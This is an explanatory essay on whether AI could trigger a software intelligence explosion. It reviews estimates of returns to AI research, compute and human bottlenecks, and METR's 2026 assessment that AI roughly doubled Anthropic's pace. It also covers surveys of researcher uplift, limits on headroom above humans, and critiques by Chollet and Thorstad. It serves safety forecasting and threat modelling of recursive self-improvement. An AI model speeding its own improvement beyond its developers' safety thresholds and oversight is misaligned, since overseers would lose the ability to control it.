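*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied five kinds of software, including programs for chess and computer vision. The best data came from the chess program Stockfish and gave an r of about 0.83. The paper warned that simply dividing the growth rates would probably overestimate r substantially for chess. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), which models how AI will affect the economy, later summarised the same study's results for software as an r of about 1.25. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho all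 worked on *GATE* too, so even the researchers closest to the data haven't settled whether r is above or below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Their central estimates of r are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Counting authors is a rough method, because a field defined too narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. If the number of those people grew at a different rate from the number counted, the estimate of r will be wrong.

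| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) drew on the chess study and its companion studies, and concluded that runaway growth in software was plausible but the evidence was inconclusive. The later estimates in the table change that conclusion only slightly.

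Tadepalli's estimate of r, from October 2026, is the newest. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives r = ln 2.5 / ln 2.4, or 1.07 using the unrounded growth rates. His efficiency estimate pools four sources that disagree widely. One measures how much less computation a language model needs over time to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and would alone give an r of about 1.4. Another includes only algorithmic improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, and would give about 0.1.

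These differences greatly change forecast dates. With β = 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, as before, a 10,000-fold gain takes about 28 years at r = 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, but 20 months at r = 2, well inside his range.

Chan and colleagues work through a fast case. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields, they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster than today. S would reach infinity only two months later, so the equation would have to fail before then.

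The λ in this example is higher than economists normally assume. They take it to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. If we keep r the same but set λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the timing depends on λ even when r is fixed, so forecasters need to know λ and β separately, not just their ratio.

### Experiments need computing power

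Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for AI to do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more of it to run than today's systems do. But these AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With hardware fixed, 20 million AI researchers would have to share roughly the same computing power for experiments that a few thousand people use now.

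How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can keep raising research output by adding researchers alone, but if σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits how far output can rise. For example, if σ = 0.5 and both inputs start out equally important, even an infinite number of researchers could only double research output.

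Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as wages rose relative to the price of compute. When they measured research compute in raw calculations, they found σ = 2.58, meaning labour can easily replace compute. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest, they found σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

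The two results disagree because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly their size cost more even though each calculation cost less. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Judged by the price of a calculation, this suggests that they were replacing people with compute, but judged by the price of a large experiment, it suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments.

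The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". The Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that experiments used several times as much compute as final training runs.

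If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion requires β to be negative. A negative β means that ideas become easier to find as software improves, so progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible.

The best reply is that AI systems doing research might need fewer large experiments, because they could choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If researchers today need to test ideas at a tenth of full scale and AI could get the same information at a thousandth, a company could run 100 times as many tests on the same chips. Developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from very small models. However, some ideas work well in small models and fail in large ones, and nobody knows how much better AI could become at telling them apart. General gains in efficiency don't solve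 the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for the largest models and for experiments by the same factor, and companies then train larger models.

### Steps that AI can't do or can't speed up

Even a very fast AI researcher has to wait for any step that still needs a person. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of speeding up part of a program, describes this effect:

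overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes into the faster part and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI speeds up 90% of the work 100-fold, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2 times faster. With infinitely fast AI, it would be ten times faster, because the remaining 10% would take as long as ever.

Amdahl's law assumes that every step is indispensable, but researchers can sometimes do less of a slow step and more of a fast one. Tadepalli's model allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, which he sets at 0.61. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks and AI does the rest without limit, research output in his model can rise up to about 370-fold. At an elasticity of zero, the limit is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. No one has measured the elasticity for AI research.

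The share of work that needs people can also shrink. Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion is possible even if some tasks always need people, provided their share falls quickly enough and r is above 1. Without gains in efficiency, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more of them.

He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly the human share is falling. He assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that the lengths of research tasks follow the same statistical pattern as those of METR's tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After he removes the part of the trend due to growing compute, automation is about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. If the elasticity were zero and his other central values were unchanged,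 it would still be about 1.35 times as fast as required.

This weakens the objection from Amdahl's law, but the calculation relies on tasks that a computer can check. If the tasks left to people are hard because they need judgement rather than because they are long, horizons will overstate how quickly AI is taking over the work.

Tadepalli tested how the uncertainties combine by drawing 200,000 sets of values from the ranges he considered reasonable. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Insufficient efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37%, and slow automation alone prevented it in 7%. He says the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate and the model leaves out experimental compute.

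Some steps take time no matter who does them. A large training run can last three months or more, and an AI can't use an improvement that depends on the run until it finishes. Ord proves that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, software can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements become. Progress could still be extremely fast. If each generation took three months and successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the total gain after 15 months would be about 33,000-fold. But the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that larger gains from one generation don't by themselves make the next one arrive sooner. A few generations of rising gains also would not show that the rise will continue.

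Developers can avoid some of the wait for training by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. More efficient algorithms also shorten the training needed to reach a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time either approach can save.

### Gains that depended on growing scale

All the estimates of r for language models come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. If past algorithmic gains depended on growing computing power, the estimates are too high.

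In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the scale of frontier models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6, while those whose benefit increases with scale contributed about 2,700. The latter include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves little computation in small models and a great deal in large ones. If computing power had stayed at its 2012 level, most of the gain would not have appeared.

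An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded that this kind of progress was negligible. It fitted curves to published results from 231 models, in which better algorithms and larger scale tend to arrive together. Experiments that change one innovation at a time give better evidence of what caused the gains. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that improvements can achieve less together than their separate effects suggest, and that the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline.

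Cunningham and colleagues illustrate scale-dependence with an extreme example. Suppose better algorithms help only if a company has enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers might then discover brilliant algorithms very quickly, but AI would stop improving until someone built more data centres.

A more optimistic explanation is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing, which made those algorithms the most rewarding to find. With fixed hardware, they would look for other kinds of improvement. A software intelligence explosion would also start with today's very large data centres, so companies would keep the benefit of every scale-dependent gain made so far. An r of 0.1, which counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, is therefore probably too low a forecast. But we should still expect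 r on fixed hardware to be lower than estimates from years when computing power grew rapidly.

Other omissions could make the true r higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out reinforcement learning and the tools that developers build around a model.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

The simple model applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already sustain accelerating progress while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

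returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the returns to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. From past models, they estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. With returns of 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort to keep progress from slowing, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

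In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the best recent models score 16 points higher than a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had multiplied their output by four, or 9% per point, compounded. The threshold for a self-sustaining loop would have required about a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

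This conclusion depends heavily on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. At that rate, the returns would be ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% from the survey. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the first stage of training at frontier scale, the threshold rises to about 18%.

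### What researchers would have to measure

The most useful measurement would be how quickly efficiency is improving inside the leading companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because they have little information about how much computation developers have used to train models since 2024.

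It is hard to measure efficiency growth precisely enough to tell whether r is above 1. With research staff growing 2.4-fold a year, r is above 1 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold and below 1 if it grows 2.3-fold. The estimates in Tadepalli's four sources range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. A clear answer is likely only if r is far from 1.

Companies would also have to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Almost no public data exists on the last of these. Companies could measure how far labour can replace compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Testing new algorithms at several scales would show how much of the progress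 would still occur if hardware were fixed.

AI companies may already be testing this informally. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems can replace researchers, that much added labour should noticeably speed up algorithmic progress. If progress doesn't speed up, either r is lower than the central estimates or something other than labour is holding research back.

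These measurements would improve forecasts of the first few doublings after automation, but a 10,000-fold gain takes more than 13 doublings, and r could fall at any point as the easier improvements run out. Economists have mostly tested the growth equation on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it with millions of researchers working on one problem.

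## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Published answers range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a twelvefold gain. They differ partly because people have measured three different things.

The easiest thing to measure is the share of code that AI writes. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude models write more than 80% of the company's merged code. We can learn little about speed from this share. If the staff still write as much code as they used to, the company now produces more than five times as much as before, but if AI has only taken over the typing, total output may not have changed.

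Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of human researchers or engineers. With an uplift of 3, a researcher does in one day what would take three days without AI. AI-attributed acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. It is normally smaller than the labour uplift, because progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't triple when researchers work three times as fast.

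### From eight times the code to 1.4 times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. That figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher some of whose colleagues disagree with the assumptions, estimated the labour uplift behind it. The simplest version of the model treats research as a combination of code and everything else that researchers do:

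labour uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code output and β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The uplift barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work as coding gets faster, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a fivefold gain in coding speed is enough, and the uplift is 2.9.

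Wordy or unnecessary code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, about 1.8 times as many by Kwa's very rough estimate. Correcting for this leaves 4.4 times the code. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the uplift drops to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

To convert researcher uplift into research speed, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

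Kwa stops there, but AI also improves because companies train it with more compute. Suppose better algorithms account for half of all progress, and growth in training compute, which AI assistance doesn't change, accounts for the other half. The overall pace would then be 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4 times what it was, so eight times as much code would make progress 40% faster.

### Trials and surveys of labour uplift

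A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up people's work. In early 2025 METR gave open-source developers a series of tasks and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and experts had forecast a cut of 38–39%, according to METR's summary on the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

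In February 2026, METR described a selection problem in its later data on newer tools. Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, so they might hold back the tasks on which it helps most, because the trial could randomly assign them to do those tasks by hand. If AI made half of all tasks three times faster and had no effect on the rest, and developers held back the faster half, the trial would find no speed-up. Some developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time they take over one task is no longer a good measure of their output.

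Surveys avoid the selection problem, but they depend on the same unreliable self-assessment. When METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap is expected because people now use AI for many small jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR tentatively doubts even the value figures, partly because its own staff gave lower ones.

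Anthropic's surveys have produced higher numbers. In an early one, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a thread that the user wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. By March 2026 the median was 4x. Taken literally, that means AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including the hours spent in meetings. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered an uplift of that size very unlikely.

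METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low at that point, but based that judgement on other evidence.

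### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Acceleration is a property of a whole company, so METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

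The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast AECI scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
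| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. This ratio compares two gains, so it doesn't need a scale with a true zero, but it does assume that a point is worth as much at the top of the scale as lower down. METR warned that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes this assumption harder to check. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks.

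METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with those rivals misleading.

Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Their scores also undermine the argument that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the released models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain why METR found a doubling.

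Anthropic's own statements changed over the same months. In April 2026 it said the effect of AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

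The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

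### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when progress first sped up, and that AI is the main reason the pace has stayed high.

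Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. EconoTimes observed that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

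If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI accelerated the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% share gives a factor of about 1.3.

Cotra (2026), who took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, estimated the labour uplift such numbers imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding those algorithms, that takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra gave a range of about four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raised her estimate to about ten because researchers have been using up the easier ideas faster and need more help to keep up the pace.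 Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

The match is encouraging, but staff reports of this kind have often been inaccurate. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter. By Cotra's method, that makes algorithms improve √2.5 ≈ 1.6 times as fast and raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.3. This 1.3 fits METR's lower figure just as well as the result for an uplift of 10 fits the higher one. Newer models have surely raised the uplift since then, but a fourfold rise within months would be remarkable. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell which pair of numbers is more accurate.

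Even a tenfold uplift would not mean AI does the research alone. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Did Google DeepMind measure the same thing?

One month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed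 to more compute and organisational investment.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). In the newspaper's account, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls short of Anthropic's stricter definition.

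Kavukcuoglu's remark may be consistent with the October report. As ideas get harder to find, AI may now supply the extra effort that new staff used to supply, which would make it a major factor in recent gains without speeding them up. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster, since each may be a smaller improvement. The lab's view may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

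Google DeepMind and METR both looked for a change in the slope of a capability index, but they used different indices, and Google DeepMind assessed itself. A finding of "no significant acceleration" also doesn't rule out a small acceleration. A factor of 1.2 would be hard to detect in the scores of a few models, and it would be within the range that METR obtained for Anthropic under different choices of analysis. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may really differ, but the published figures don't establish by how much.

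Public data on algorithms fit Google DeepMind's account better. In August 2026, METR (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation, unlike in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics. METR found this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements private, in which case the public record would miss the gains that matter here.

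### What one year at one company can reveal

Runaway progress requires a pace that keeps rising, so a single increase is not enough. METR's factor of 1.9 is an average over about a year, and quite different patterns would produce it. The pace may have jumped to 1.9 and stayed there, climbed evenly from 1.4 to 2.4, or jumped to 2.4 and fallen evenly to 1.4. If the pattern continued for another year, Anthropic would make as much progress in that year as it would have made in 1.9, 2.9 or 0.9 years at the old rate, respectively. The interval for the average, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to tell these patterns apart.

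Cotra's argument about easier ideas gives some reason to think a loop is operating, since AI's help must have grown for Anthropic to keep up a doubled pace. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. Within days of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier.

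But Anthropic's stock of hardware kept growing throughout. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but that doesn't show that progress would have sped up if compute hadn't grown at all. A software intelligence explosion assumes fixed hardware, and nobody has yet observed AI research under that condition.

The strength of the loop also depends on the labour uplift, which is the least certain number. If AI has accelerated overall progress by a factor of 1.7, and algorithms are again assumed to account for half of progress, then algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast as before. If a labour uplift of 3 produced that speedup, each doubling of research labour makes algorithmic progress 74% faster, and a thousandfold increase in labour would make it about 250 times as fast. If it took an uplift of 12, each doubling adds only 28%, and a thousandfold increase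 would give a factor of about 11. Both calculations assume that the relationship holds far outside the observed range, and they ignore ideas becoming harder to find.

In April, Anthropic said that AI was mainly speeding up engineering rather than research judgement. In Kwa's model, if code is a poor substitute for other research work, even infinitely fast coding would raise a researcher's output only fourfold, for an overall acceleration of about 1.6. An AI-attributed acceleration of 1.7 is slightly above that limit. So if METR's central figures are right and these formulas roughly hold, AI at Anthropic is probably helping with more than code.

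## Is there room far above the human level?

The growth models for AI research have no ceiling unless the modeller adds one, so we can't use them to estimate how far AI could rise above people. That depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, which varies by task. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, but machines multiply 20-digit numbers billions of times faster than anyone can.

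### Why people are unlikely to be the maximum

The human brain evolved under limits that machines don't share. It runs on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to supply by finding food. Its size at birth is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, and its owners can expand it by adding buildings. They can also copy a trained model exactly, which isn't possible with a human brain.

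Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the maximum possible. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that we are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one as soon as they could. People also differ greatly in ability although their brains share one basic design. It would be a strange coincidence if the best mathematician so far had reached the limit of what any mind can do.

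These arguments make some headroom very likely but don't establish how much. Machines also trail the brain in at least one respect, energy efficiency. Kurzweil estimates that the brain, which runs on 20 watts, does 10¹⁶ calculations a second. An AI chip that does 10¹⁵ on 700 watts gets only about 1/350 as many per watt.

### Physical limits on computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The AI chip above uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation erases 1,000 bits, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle be even more efficient.

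The physicist Seth Lloyd derived a much higher limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. According to quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most

2E / (πħ) operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, it could do about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is 5 × 10²⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate for all living humans. It would also be hundreds of millions of degrees hot, so nobody expects to build one. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied similar reasoning to all the matter there is, and found that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the universe began.

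Intelligence depends on which operations a system performs, so a limit on the number of operations is not a limit on intelligence. Lloyd points out that all physical systems process information, so in this sense a stone also performs a vast number of operations. A good method can solve in seconds a problem that a bad one could not solve in a lifetime.

For some problems, even vastly more operations help little. Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. At one combination per operation, the AI chip could handle 74 choices in a year. Lloyd's computer, which is 5 × 10³⁵ times faster, could handle 193. All the operations in the history of the universe would be enough for 398.

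### Games, where machines have been ahead for decades

Board games are the one field in which researchers have long measured machines above the human level. The company DeepMind published these Elo ratings for its Go programs in 2017:

| Program | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
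| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days. People have played the game for more than 2,500 years. If we take AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol at face value, AlphaGo Lee was about 240 Elo points stronger than him and AlphaGo Zero about 1,690 points stronger, which implies odds of more than 16,000 to 1 that AlphaGo Zero would beat him. By this measure, a machine has already been over 10,000 times better at Go than one of the best human players.

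Five games are very little evidence, though, and most of the gap comes from games between related programs. The difference also looks small when measured in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker Go player can start with. Top professionals have an even chance against the best programs with a head start of a few stones, in a game where each side usually plays more than a hundred.

High ratings can also hide weaknesses. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with a trick that ordinary amateurs would see through. An amateur then learned the trick and beat KataGo too.

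In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied how playing strength grows with computing power in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained programs by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until play was close to perfect. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this rate was the same on every board size. Other researchers found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

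Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. Elo points rise only with the logarithm of compute. But Elo is itself a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds rise as a power of compute:

odds of winning = (ratio of training compute)^(500/400)

With 10,000 times the compute, a program gains 2,000 points and wins at odds of 100,000 to 1, so the odds grow by a larger factor than the compute.

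Hex also has a ceiling, because nobody can improve on perfect play. Jones found that the compute needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step in board size. At that rate, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million (7¹⁰) times as much compute as a 9×9 board. Harder games therefore leave more room above the human level, but reaching it takes more compute.

Games have fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly and with little computation. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn who won as soon as each game ends. There is also always an opponent to measure it against, even if that is an earlier version of the same program. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages.

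### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello quotes Chollet's summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He sees a brain as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks our environment, not our brains, currently holds us back. A much better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve only a little more.

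Chollet also argued empirically that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than its own, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that no mind is equally good at everything but argued that some are far more general than others. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans also reached the Moon with brains that evolved on the savannah.

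Chollet is right that surroundings matter. An AI with brilliant ideas for new drugs would still need laboratories and patients. But his argument applies to a single mind in fixed surroundings, and AI developers can run many copies and give them tools. Thousands of people working together have already built machines that surpass every person at some tasks. His point is most useful as a warning that multiplying thinking power may not multiply results by the same amount.

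### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad grants more than Chollet does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In a model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that growth like this is so unusual that anyone who predicts it bears the burden of giving many excellent arguments, and that past growth is not enough evidence. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the historical data but predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is a little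 over eight billion.

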